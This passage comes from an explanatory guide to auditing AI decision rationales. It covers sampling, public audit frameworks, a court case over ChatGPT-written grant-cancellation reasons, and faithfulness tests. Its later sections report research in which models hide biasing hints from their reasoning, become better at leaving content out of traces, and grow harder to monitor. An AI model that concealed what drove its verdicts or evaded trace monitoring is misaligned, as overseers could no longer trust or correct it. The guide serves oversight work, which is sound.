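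The number of tokens a ledger saves depends on how often the organisation checks. For the set with the longest runs among those eight, writing a ledger takes about 32,000 tokens and each check of it about 2,100, while each check of the full run takes about 30,000. The ledger therefore uses slightly more tokens for one policy but fewer for two or more. For eight policies, it uses about 49,000 tokens, compared with 240,000 for checking the full run each time.

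Ledgers did worse where the evidence lay in long file contents or command outputs, scoring 0.770 against 0.896 for the full record. They also did worse on policies about what a message said. One ledger merged ten purchases into a single line and omitted the amount needed to check a spending limit. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the ledger's writer. Any fact left out of the ledger is also unavailable to later checks, so they advise keeping the raw runs and having a person review them before any decision with serious consequences. The ledger is most useful to an auditor for choosing which runs to open.

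### Replay the case, then reword it

Replay means sending the stored input to the same model version with the same settings and comparing the new verdict with the original. An auditor should do this several times for each case. If the reruns agree with each other but differ from the original verdict, the record is probably missing something that affected the decision. If the reruns disagree, the model has no stable answer for that case.

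Developers can reduce the randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to 0, which makes it pick the most probable next token each time, but the verdict can still change between runs. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 500 hard questions from real court cases, each asking which of two parties should win. Even at temperature 0, the same model sometimes named different winners when asked an identical question again.

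A handful of reruns can miss an unstable verdict. If a model gives the opposite verdict one time in ten, ten reruns have a 65% chance of showing it, and the auditor needs 29 for a 95% chance. When a case is unstable, a rationale that cites only the rule and the facts is incomplete, because the same rule and facts also lead to the other verdict.

Rewording the question tests whether the verdict depends on phrasing that should not matter. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) did this with 138 insurance scenarios. Each gives a policy's wording and a loss, and the model judges whether ordinary speakers of English would understand the policy to cover the loss. The researchers worded the question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or by asking whether the model agreed that the customer was not covered. They ran all nine versions on 15 models. The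 model gave the same verdict on every version in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

The problem is probably less severe for an auditor than that figure suggests. Many of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and three gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain question. Some of the wordings are hard for people too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict on at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the scenarios (68 of 138). But awkward wording explains only part of the problem, since the verdicts were unanimous only 33% of the time even without the four wordings that caused the most trouble.

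A stable verdict can also rest on an unusual reading of the policy. In one scenario, an insurance policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source", and a sculptor's cracked bathtub leaks paint through her floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the damage, but only 17% of the people who judged the same scenario agreed.

The study included no reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) provides newer evidence, though it compared graders rather than testing the effect of rewording. In it, 26 models and three trained examiners graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules prescribed the result, all 29 agreed by the study's measure. Where the rules were silent, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models gave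 grades in or near the majority's range. An auditor who asks a second model to check the first may therefore get agreement on a reading that qualified people dispute.

None of this shows how the system under audit will behave, so the auditor has to test it. A lawyer should first confirm that each rewording keeps the original meaning, and the answer format should stay the same. The auditor also needs to rerun the cases with the original wording for comparison. If reruns change the verdict in 3 of 100 cases and rewordings change it in 12, wording accounts for roughly nine of the changes, and chance could explain the other three.

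### How many decisions to examine

An auditor who finds no failures in 59 randomly chosen decisions can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. If 5% of decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 good ones in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. More generally, a clean sample supports a failure rate below p if

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

where n is the number of decisions. To support a rate below 1%, the auditor needs 299 clean decisions.

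When a sample contains failures, the range of plausible failure rates can be wide. Five failures in 100 decisions suggest a rate of 5%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 11%. Twenty failures in 400 give the same estimate with an interval of about 3% to 8%. Before drawing the sample, the auditor must also define a failure. Wrong verdicts and right verdicts with false reasons are different kinds of failure and need separate counts.

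These figures describe all decisions together and can hide a high failure rate in a small group. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions and refuses 200 people. A random sample of 59 decisions will contain about one refusal on average, and has a 30% chance of containing none. Even if every refusal were wrong, the overall failure rate could still be only 2%, below the 5% limit that a sample with no failures supports. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample from the refusals.

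When an auditor combines separate samples of refusals and approvals, each sample's error rate needs to be weighted by that group's share of all decisions. Suppose refusals are 2% of decisions, and the auditor finds that 6 of 60 sampled refusals (10%) and 1 of 100 sampled approvals (1%) are wrong. The estimated error rate for the whole office is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.2%. Adding the samples together without weights would give 7 errors in 160, or 4.4%, because refusals are overrepresented. The report should still include the 10%, since that rate matters to the people the office refused.

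Cases near a threshold need their own sample because different readings of a rule can give different verdicts on them. A firm that kept data for 400 days breaks the 90-day limit whether the count starts at collection or a month later, when the firm stopped needing the data. A firm that kept data for 100 days breaks it only if the count starts at collection. If few cases fall that close to the limit, a random sample may include none of them. The same applies to systems that turn a score into a verdict at a cut-off.

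If a faulty policy version was live for one week of the year and the caseload was even, a random sample of 59 decisions has almost a one in three chance of including none from that week. The auditor can avoid this by using the version log to sample from each version separately.

When a system selects people for investigation, the organisation usually learns whether someone broke the rules only if it investigates them. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) recommends random sampling to reduce the risks of such systems. Investigating some people at random shows how many violations the system misses and whether the people it selects differ from everyone else.

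### How public audit offices work

Public audit offices have examined government algorithms for several years, mostly by assessing the controls around them. The Netherlands Court of Audit's framework covers governance, privacy, the model and its data, and general IT controls. According to van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, its auditors use documents and interviews to rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then classify the remaining risk. Where a control is ineffective, the risk starts as high, but auditors may lower it because of context or other safeguards. They use these classifications to decide whether the algorithm meets the framework and, if it does not, how serious a finding to address to the minister.

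In the 2022 audit, three of nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The Court had selected the nine partly for their risk and their impact on citizens, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail.

The 2021 report found uneven practice on explainability. The owner of one algorithm had made efforts to explain its outcomes. Another algorithm flagged problem applications without giving assessors the reason, because the agency wanted them to investigate for themselves and not simply accept the computer's answer. This protects human judgment, but the auditor must then get the reasons for a decision from the assessor's notes.

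The Court also concluded that the algorithms it audited "were not black boxes". The three it tested in detail were relatively easy to explain because none was self-learning, so the conclusion does not extend to language models.

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a joint guide to auditing machine learning. It includes a catalogue of questions and a tool that produces questionnaires tailored to an audit, according to the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. One risk the guide identifies, according to the National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, is that a public body adopts an outside model without understanding how to maintain it or keep it compliant. Beckstrom, of the Norwegian office, writes in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that good documentation lets an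 auditor test whether the model's development is reproducible. An agency that chooses a hard-to-explain model should justify the choice, and the auditor can compare the model's performance with that of alternatives. The five offices and Brazil's have since produced the *AI auditing tool*, a newer catalogue that also covers change control and monitoring of live systems.

The Norwegian office drew on the joint guide and the Dutch framework for four case studies, including ones on systems at the tax administration and a hospital. It defines explainability as understanding how a given input leads to a particular result, and notes that Norwegian law requires the grounds for an individual decision to include both the rules and the facts behind it. The wider audit, *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024), found that agencies followed ethical principles for AI, including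 transparency, to varying degrees.

The Norwegian framework rates each requirement as low (0), medium (0.5) or high (1) and converts the ratings into a percentage for each principle. An agency with excellent documents could score well on transparency even if its system gave false reasons in individual cases. An auditor has to examine the rationales in the sampled decisions to find those false reasons.

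## Read the rationales as evidence of how decisions were made

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. A government employee had used ChatGPT to write reasons for many of the cancellations. When grantees sued, those reasons became important evidence against the government, even though nobody had established that they described how ChatGPT reached its answers. A rationale that describes a model's workings poorly can still help an auditor find out what question an organisation asked and which answers it was prepared to act on.

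### The humanities grants

In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (7 May 2026), Judge McMahon reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and testimony. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 low, medium or high for promoting DEI or related causes, or marked it "N/A". In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a presidential office set up to cut spending, took over the review. Neither had worked in government before or had experience judging humanities projects.

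Fox looked for more grants to cancel among the 1,162 marked "N/A" (American Council of Learned Societies, *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts*, 2026). He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and give a reason, all in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications. Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff ratings. The combined list marked 1,057 grants as DEI.

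The plaintiffs say the two men also reviewed about 400 grants that neither NEH staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and treated them as wasteful unless they suited the administration. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. If those 400 grants account for all of ChatGPT's "No" answers, it answered "Yes" for roughly 760 of the 1,162 descriptions, or about two in three. NEH staff had seen no risk of promoting DEI in any of them.

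McMahon held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to rescind the termination notices but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. Her ruling does not bind other judges because it comes from a trial court, but the record is unusually complete, with the prompt, the answers, the emails in which officials argued about them, and sworn testimony from the man who wrote the prompt.

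### Five checks that do not require a faithful rationale

Because Fox left DEI undefined, its meaning shifted from grant to grant. ChatGPT linked the restoration of a colonial house in Albany to DEI because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. It flagged the digitisation of old Boston Pops concert recordings for sharing "valuable cultural heritage", and a medical humanities course because it would improve students' well-being. Any definition of DEI wide enough to cover these three grants would cover nearly everything the NEH funds. An auditor can test a key term in this way by writing down the definition that each rationale implies, then looking for one that fits them all.

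Auditors also need to check the words around the key term. NEH staff had asked whether a grant promoted DEI. Fox asked whether it related "at all" to DEI, which is a much easier test to meet. A history of a massacre relates to race even if the historian isn't promoting DEI. This change in interpretation could explain much of the gap between the staff's ratings and ChatGPT's answers, and an auditor can find it by comparing the two questions, without opening the grant files.

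Next, the auditor should check whether the rationales cite the rule behind each decision. None of the rationales that McMahon quotes cites the president's order, the agency's statute or the terms of the grant. This omission hid a conflict with the statute, which directs the NEH to support work that reflects minority cultures and to give particular regard to scholars and institutions "that have traditionally been underrepresented". ChatGPT flagged a project to digitise African American newspapers because it preserved "underrepresented voices", which under the statute is a reason to fund it. The spreadsheet had no column for the rule, but anyone who compared the rationale with the statute would have seen the problem.

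Rationales also make it easier to find similar cases that received different verdicts. One project planned discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences in several wars. ChatGPT answered "Yes", saying the project would recognise those veterans' contributions. Another project invited veterans and serving military personnel to engage with war literature, and invited the West Texas community to do the same in separate forums. ChatGPT answered "No", saying the initiative "focuses on veterans". The first project also focused on veterans. McMahon concluded that ethnicity made the difference.

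One pair isn't enough to settle this, because the descriptions differed in other ways too. The Texas project was about books, and its description may have contained fewer words that people associate with DEI. But the pair fits a wider pattern. The list of grants to keep included several on Western European subjects, such as Victorian poets and a German philosopher, and apparently none on Indigenous Americans. The American Council of Learned Societies also says that ChatGPT never flagged a grant because it involved a white, male or heterosexual group. The rationale about Dutch colonial culture in Albany is close to an exception, so an auditor should count the cases independently before repeating that claim.

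The fourth check compares the rationale with the official reason. The notice McMahon quotes does not mention DEI. It tells grantees that the NEH is moving its funds in a new direction "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and cites a different presidential order, on eliminating activities that no statute requires. According to the plaintiffs, that order did not mention the NEH. Grantees received materially identical notices whether or not the list marked their grants as DEI. In court, the government offered further justifications, including merit and waste reduction, but McMahon found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects.

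A mismatch like this can be innocent, because a standard letter may use general wording while the file holds the specific reason. In that case the file should be available, but here the government at first withheld the relevant part. It gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a proper search, it produced about 3,700 more. An auditor who had accepted the notices and the first set of documents would not have known that the rationales existed.

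Finally, an auditor should check whether anyone reviewed the answers. Fox called them an "intermediary step", which implies that he made up his own mind afterwards, but the government could not point to one case in which he had read a "Yes" rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. When a reviewer handles hundreds of answers and never departs from one, an auditor should assume there was no real review unless notes or corrections show otherwise.

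Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, read the rationales critically, without knowing that ChatGPT had written them. On 1 April 2025 he emailed Fox that where a rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling" its funding. He later testified that one rationale, about digitising books with movable flaps, mischaracterised the grant. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, then sent out the notices under his name. The written reasons gave McDonald something specific to dispute, but he had no power to change the result. When an organisation says that a person reviews each decision, the auditor therefore needs to know whether that person can overturn it.

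### Whose reasons they were

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification based on viewpoint. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, which made the classifications the government's own for constitutional purposes. She pointed out that lawyers caught filing briefs with citations invented by ChatGPT could have offered the same excuse, but that most had accepted their punishment.

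The case therefore did not depend on whether the rationales were faithful. The court had to decide why the government cancelled the grants, and the government had put the rationales in its decision file. Fox also endorsed some of them under oath. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, saying that the event affected Black civil rights. When asked why that made the film DEI, Fox answered, "It's focused on a singular race." Fox himself thus described the criterion he applied, which the rationale alone could not show.

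The evidence about ChatGPT itself is much weaker. Fox's format put the verdict before the reason, and a language model produces text in order, so the reason could not affect a "Yes." that was already written. Unless the version Fox used worked through each question before replying, every entry in the "DEI Rationale" column was a post-hoc rationale. Asking for the reason first would have been better, although even then the reason might not have determined the verdict.

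McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the men wanted grounds for cancellation, and supplied them. This is possible, but nobody tested it, and the hundreds of apparent "No" answers suggest that ChatGPT did not agree every time. An auditor with the stored descriptions could test the explanation by asking a neutral version of the question, or by asking whether each grant had no connection to DEI.

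The rationales can also help test whether the record is complete. The plaintiffs' filing quotes one instruction that the judgment leaves out, which told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Yet the rationale for sparing the West Texas project begins with "this initiative". A rationale for flagging a history of plastics in American cities begins with "this description", runs well past 120 characters and ends with the tag "#DEI". ChatGPT may have ignored its instructions, or Fox may have used more than one prompt. The auditor should ask for the original chat history to find out which.

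The examples also don't show how often ChatGPT's reasons failed to support its answers, because the plaintiffs and the judge picked them to make a point. To estimate that rate, an auditor would need to draw grants at random from the whole list and have people who know the field assess the reasons given for each.

### Reading thousands of rationales at once

Patterns across many rationales can be more informative than any single example, which might just be carelessly worded. McMahon found hundreds of cases in which the stated reason rested solely on a grant's connection with a particular race, gender or other protected trait. That many cases are evidence that the connection was used as a criterion, particularly as Fox had separately searched the grant descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay".

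To read rationales systematically, an auditor can have two people sort a random sample into categories, without seeing the verdicts or each other's work, and then compare the results. The auditor can also count how often sentences repeat. If the same sentence appears in 300 refusals, it cannot contain anything specific to any one of them. That may be acceptable for missed deadlines, where the only relevant fact is a date, but it would be a serious weakness in decisions that are supposed to weigh individual circumstances.

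The largest collection of this kind is the EU's public database, where the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give their reasons for restricting content. It opened in September 2023, when only the largest platforms had to contribute. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2024), Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements from its first two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Most platforms attributed most detections and decisions to automated tools, but X reported using no automation.

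An auditor can use such figures to decide where to look. A 350-fold gap could reflect stricter rules, more rule-breaking, or a different view of what counts as a decision to report. One of the most common grounds in the data was that content fell outside the scope of the platform's service. A platform can choose that category without identifying the rule a user broke, so an auditor who finds a large share of such statements has reason to ask for the underlying cases.

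In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. A substantial share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. Like the comparison between the "DEI Rationale" column and the termination notices, this method needs no access to the system. An auditor compares two accounts of the same decisions that an organisation prepared for different readers, and looks for places where they cannot both be true.

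The method is limited because two accounts can agree and both be wrong. The database omits the posts, so researchers cannot judge whether a platform read its rule correctly or got the facts right. An auditor with access to a platform's files could use the statements to pick out suspicious groups, then sample the posts from each.

### Can a post-hoc rationale count as testimony?

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen and colleagues defend using rationales as evidence in more general terms. They propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor", a stand-in for the people responsible for it, and its rationales as testimony that a court, regulator or other forum can question. On this view, even a post-hoc rationale reveals which considerations a system treats as good reasons, and an auditor may be able to trace those considerations to the system's training data or instructions.

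They tried to show through experiments that such tracing is possible. They trained two versions of each of three mid-sized open models, one on everyday rules of fairness and the other on rewritten rules that favoured self-interest. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In one type, an assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. In the other, an administrator finds that favouritism decided an appointment. Two researchers read a sample of 180 rationales from each model without knowing which version had written them, and sorted them by kind of justification.

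Without special instructions, the self-interested version of Llama, one of the three models, appealed to goals such as protecting someone's reputation in 85% of its rationales. The original version mostly cited safety rules or moral principles. But instructions could reverse the effect of training. When the researchers told the models to value honesty and fairness, every Llama rationale in the sample cited moral principles, including those from the self-interested version. When they gave the opposite instruction, 85% of the original version's rationales were self-interested.

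This is a good reason for an auditor to obtain the full prompt before drawing conclusions from the tone of a system's rationales. The exact percentages deserve less weight because the sample of 180 covered nine combinations of training and instructions, leaving 20 rationales for each figure. Seventeen out of 20 is 85%, with a 95% interval from about 62% to 97%. The shift was also weaker in Qwen, another of the models, which still gave mostly moral reasons after the self-interested training.

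The researchers also found that words common in the training data were common in the rationales, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.90, which they call an audit trail. However, another AI model had written the self-interested training examples, which were longer and used a larger vocabulary than the others. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot cleanly separate the influence of the norms from that of the writing style. An auditor who found the same words common in a platform's rationales and its training data would have a clue to where the language came from, but would still need to show that the data changed the verdicts.

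The main objection is to the word "testimony". A witness reports what she is in a position to know, and a court can cross-examine her and punish her for lying. A model that writes a reason after its verdict may have no access to what produced the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their rationales may not capture a model's internal processes, yet they suggest that rationales let an auditor distinguish a system that conceals information out of professional duty from one that conceals the same information to protect itself. If a rationale need not be faithful, it cannot establish which motive, if any, led to the concealment in a particular case.

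A narrower version of their argument holds despite this objection. The researchers changed the training or the instructions and kept the dilemmas the same, so a shift across many rationales is evidence of how those changes affect what the model writes. A rationale can also serve as testimony when a person adopts it, as in the humanities grants case. The plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, who could explain what he had asked for and why he agreed with the answers, and the court held the government responsible. To use rationales as testimony, an auditor should identify a named person who accepts each one as the organisation's reason, and interview that person.

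### Whether rationales mislead the people who review them

Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a coherent justification for a bad decision is harder to contest than a muddled one, because contradictions alert the reader that something is wrong. They did not test this on people, but other researchers have run experiments on closely related questions.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the advice than without it. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

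Fluent text from a language model has a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Participants relied more on the model's answers when they came with an explanation, again regardless of whether the answers were right. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The result on contradictions supports the warning about coherent justifications, and suggests that an organisation that edits its rationales for consistency before review may be removing a useful sign of error.

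In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues compared a model's explanations with search results as aids to fact-checking. The 80 participants were about as accurate with either, and faster with the explanations, but they relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong. Showing them arguments for and against the claim reduced this overreliance, although it did not make them significantly more accurate than people who used the search results. A compliance team could likewise ask its system for the best case that a contract complies and the best case that it does not.

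Explanations do not always have this effect. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on how hard the maze was, how easy the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone.

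For anyone who designs a review process, the most useful finding may be that some rationales give reviewers nothing to check. A reviewer can check "The firm kept the data for 400 days (contract log, page 6); the limit is 90" in a minute. If the rationale is only "Promotes inclusivity", the reviewer must either read the whole grant application or trust the verdict, and will probably trust it when there are several hundred cases to finish that week.

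The order of work also matters. In *To Trust or to Think?* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance among the 199 participants compared with simply showing explanations. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an organisation that chooses its review software by staff satisfaction may pick a less effective design.

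Most of these participants were members of the public doing short tasks with little at stake. Trained reviewers know their rules better, and McDonald's emails show that an experienced reader can reject a poor rationale. But reviewers at work face time pressure and long runs of correct verdicts, which may make them less alert than people in an experiment. None of the studies involved decisions about whether a case complied with a policy, so their results are a reason for an organisation to test its own reviewers.

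To test whether rationales help reviewers catch errors, the auditor can add 80 cases with verdicts known to be wrong to the normal workload and show the system's rationale for a randomly chosen half of them. If reviewers catch 26 of the 40 errors without a rationale but only 12 of the 40 with one, the rationales are making the review worse. The reviewers' approval rate would not reveal this, because if a system is right in 95 of 100 cases, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right in 95. The auditor should run the same comparison on correct verdicts, because a rationale that stops reviewers from overturning good decisions may be worth keeping in a form that is easier to check.

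## Test whether a rationale reports what drove the verdict

Even if a rationale is correct that the firm kept data for 400 days, the system might have given the same verdict for 60 days. A counterfactual test checks this by changing one input, holding the rest fixed, running the case again and recording whether the verdict changes. A compliance team can run most of these tests without seeing inside the model, as long as it can submit its own cases.

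*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates two things people try to learn from a model's reasoning. "Process" means the steps the model took, such as comparing a retention period with a 90-day limit. "Influence" means why it gave the answer it did. Suppose a firm kept data for 100 days, and a manager's note in the file calls the firm careless. The note leads the model to count from the day of collection rather than the day the firm stopped needing the data. Its reasoning trace could set out the arithmetic correctly and never mention the note, so an auditor who checked only the steps would find nothing wrong.

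### Why a rationale can be unfaithful

The simplest reason a rationale can fail to report what drove a verdict is that the model wrote it afterward, as ChatGPT did for each verdict in the humanities grants case. Even a model that reasons first may not need written steps to decide an easy case, and the steps it writes then don't affect the verdict.

Training is another cause, because developers train models partly on ratings of their answers, and a rater can tell whether a reason is convincing but not whether it affected the answer. Even if a developer avoids grading the reasoning trace, the pressure to be convincing may still shape it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. The developer may train the model against a monitor that reads the trace, or the trace may accidentally be included in the graded material. The same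 model also writes the trace and the graded answer, so habits it learns for one can carry over to the other.

The paper studies a reward that reinforces something other than what the designers wanted. This could happen in a compliance system if the training labels followed the tone of the case files more closely than the rule. The model would learn to respond to tone, but it would not be trained to write in its rationale that the firm sounded careless.

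A case file contains details that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the documents, the sender's name or a colleague's opinion in a covering email. Any of these can influence a model's verdict without appearing in its rationale. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and strategic misreporting is a separate problem.

### What experiments on reasoning traces have found

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and asked them to reason step by step. They biased the prompts, in one version by making "(A)" the correct option in every worked example, and in another by having the user suggest a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote reasoning that defended the wrong answers on their merits. Of 426 explanations that supported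 a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited models' written reasoning without changing the question. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is truncated or corrupted, the model did not depend on it. The models' dependence on their reasoning varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks the larger models depended on it less.

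An auditor could apply the same test to a trace that reads "collected 1 January 2025, deleted 5 February 2026, so 400 days" by changing "400" to "40" and letting the model continue. The model should then either answer "compliant" or correct the sum. If it answers "violation" without correcting the sum, it did not use the calculation. The test requires a system that accepts an edited trace, which a vendor may not offer.

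In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They planted hints in exam questions, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it omitted the hint than when it acknowledged it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

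Those models are now old, but the evidence from late 2026 gives little reason to trust traces more. Much of it concerns monitorability, which is how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. This definition comes from the *Technical primer* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

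One of these properties is the need to write things down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Comparing 400 with 90 is far easier than either kind of problem, so a strong model could apply most numerical limits without writing anything.

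Another is that models have had little control over what their traces reveal. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the researchers had told the models to leave the content out, and that AISI gave no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

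Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models reason without a trace and how well they control the trace they produce. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without a trace. Later reinforcement learning, or training on text from other models, can increase control over the trace. These two properties are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the group concludes that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

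The trend may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar describe an extra training stage that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less useful, for example through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. Traces and outputs also became more consistent. But a trace can predict a verdict well without reporting what caused it, so an auditor would still need to test a system trained this way.

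An auditor therefore needs to know when a faithfulness test was run and on which model version. A vendor that tested its rationales on last year's model has to repeat the tests on the current one.

### Plant a cue and see whether the rationale admits it

The hint experiments translate easily into an audit procedure:

1. Choose cases with a clear correct verdict, and run them several times to confirm that the system gives it.
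2. Add a cue that should not matter and that points to the opposite verdict. For a compliant firm, it could be a line in the covering email such as "I'm fairly sure this one is a violation."
3. Run the cases again and keep those in which the verdict moved to the one the cue suggested.
4. Count how many of the rationales in that group admit that the cue played a part.

In an invented example with 200 compliant firms, the line in the email changes 40 verdicts to "violation", while another run without it changes 4. The line therefore accounts for roughly 36 of the changes. Ten of the 40 rationales (25%) mention that the email influenced the verdict. In the other 30, the stated reason might be that a forgotten backup counts as keeping the data, so an auditor who read only those would end up debating the meaning of "keep".

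The audit report should include both how often an irrelevant opinion changed the verdict and how often the rationale disclosed that influence. Here, the opinion changed the verdict in about 18% of cases, and the rationale usually did not disclose it. If the opinion had changed only three verdicts, the disclosure rate would mean very little, but the test would still have shown that such opinions rarely affect the system's verdicts.

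Auditors have to decide what counts as admitting a cue's influence. A rationale that mentions the sender's suspicion but argues from other facts has not admitted that the suspicion affected the verdict. Two people can classify the rationales separately. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) instead uses a second model, which reads the trace and the context, but not the final answer, and predicts whether the outside influence affected the response. The cues in that paper include hints to exam answers, personal details stored from a user's earlier chats and suggestions that favour a wrong moral judgment. An auditor who copies this method should also run the second model without the trace, because it may be able to guess the influence from the context alone.

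The best cues are those found in the organisation's files, such as the name of an important client or an earlier reviewer's verdict. A system's rationales may mention one kind of cue but omit another that affected the verdict, so the result applies only to the cues the auditor planted.

### Change what the rationale names, then what it leaves out

A factor test changes a fact that the rationale cites. If the rationale gives the 400 days as the reason for the violation, the auditor changes the period to 60 days and expects the verdict to change. Every date and total in the file has to match the new figure, since an email that still mentions "more than a year" would spoil the test. Changing the period to 380 days should not change the verdict.

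Then the auditor restores the 400 days and changes something the rationale does not name. For example, a careless-sounding description of the firm could become a conscientious one, with every fact intact. The two results together suggest how to read the rationale:

| Named factor changes | Unnamed factor changes | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | Verdict stays | The test supports the rationale |
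| Verdict changes | Verdict changes | The rationale is incomplete |
| Verdict stays | Verdict changes | The rationale names the wrong cause |
| Verdict stays | Verdict stays | Something else holds the verdict in place |

The last result does not always indicate a fault. If the firm also shared the data unlawfully, it is in violation however long it kept the data, and the auditor has to remove the second breach before repeating the test. A system that answers "violation" to everything gives the same result. Even a system that passes may be using a 90-day limit it learned in training, which the auditor can detect only by changing the rule itself.

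In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) ran factor tests on language models that screen job applicants. For each of 14 jobs, they wrote a resume with every required qualification, then made variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Four models that anyone can download judged each of the resulting 210 resumes 20 times.

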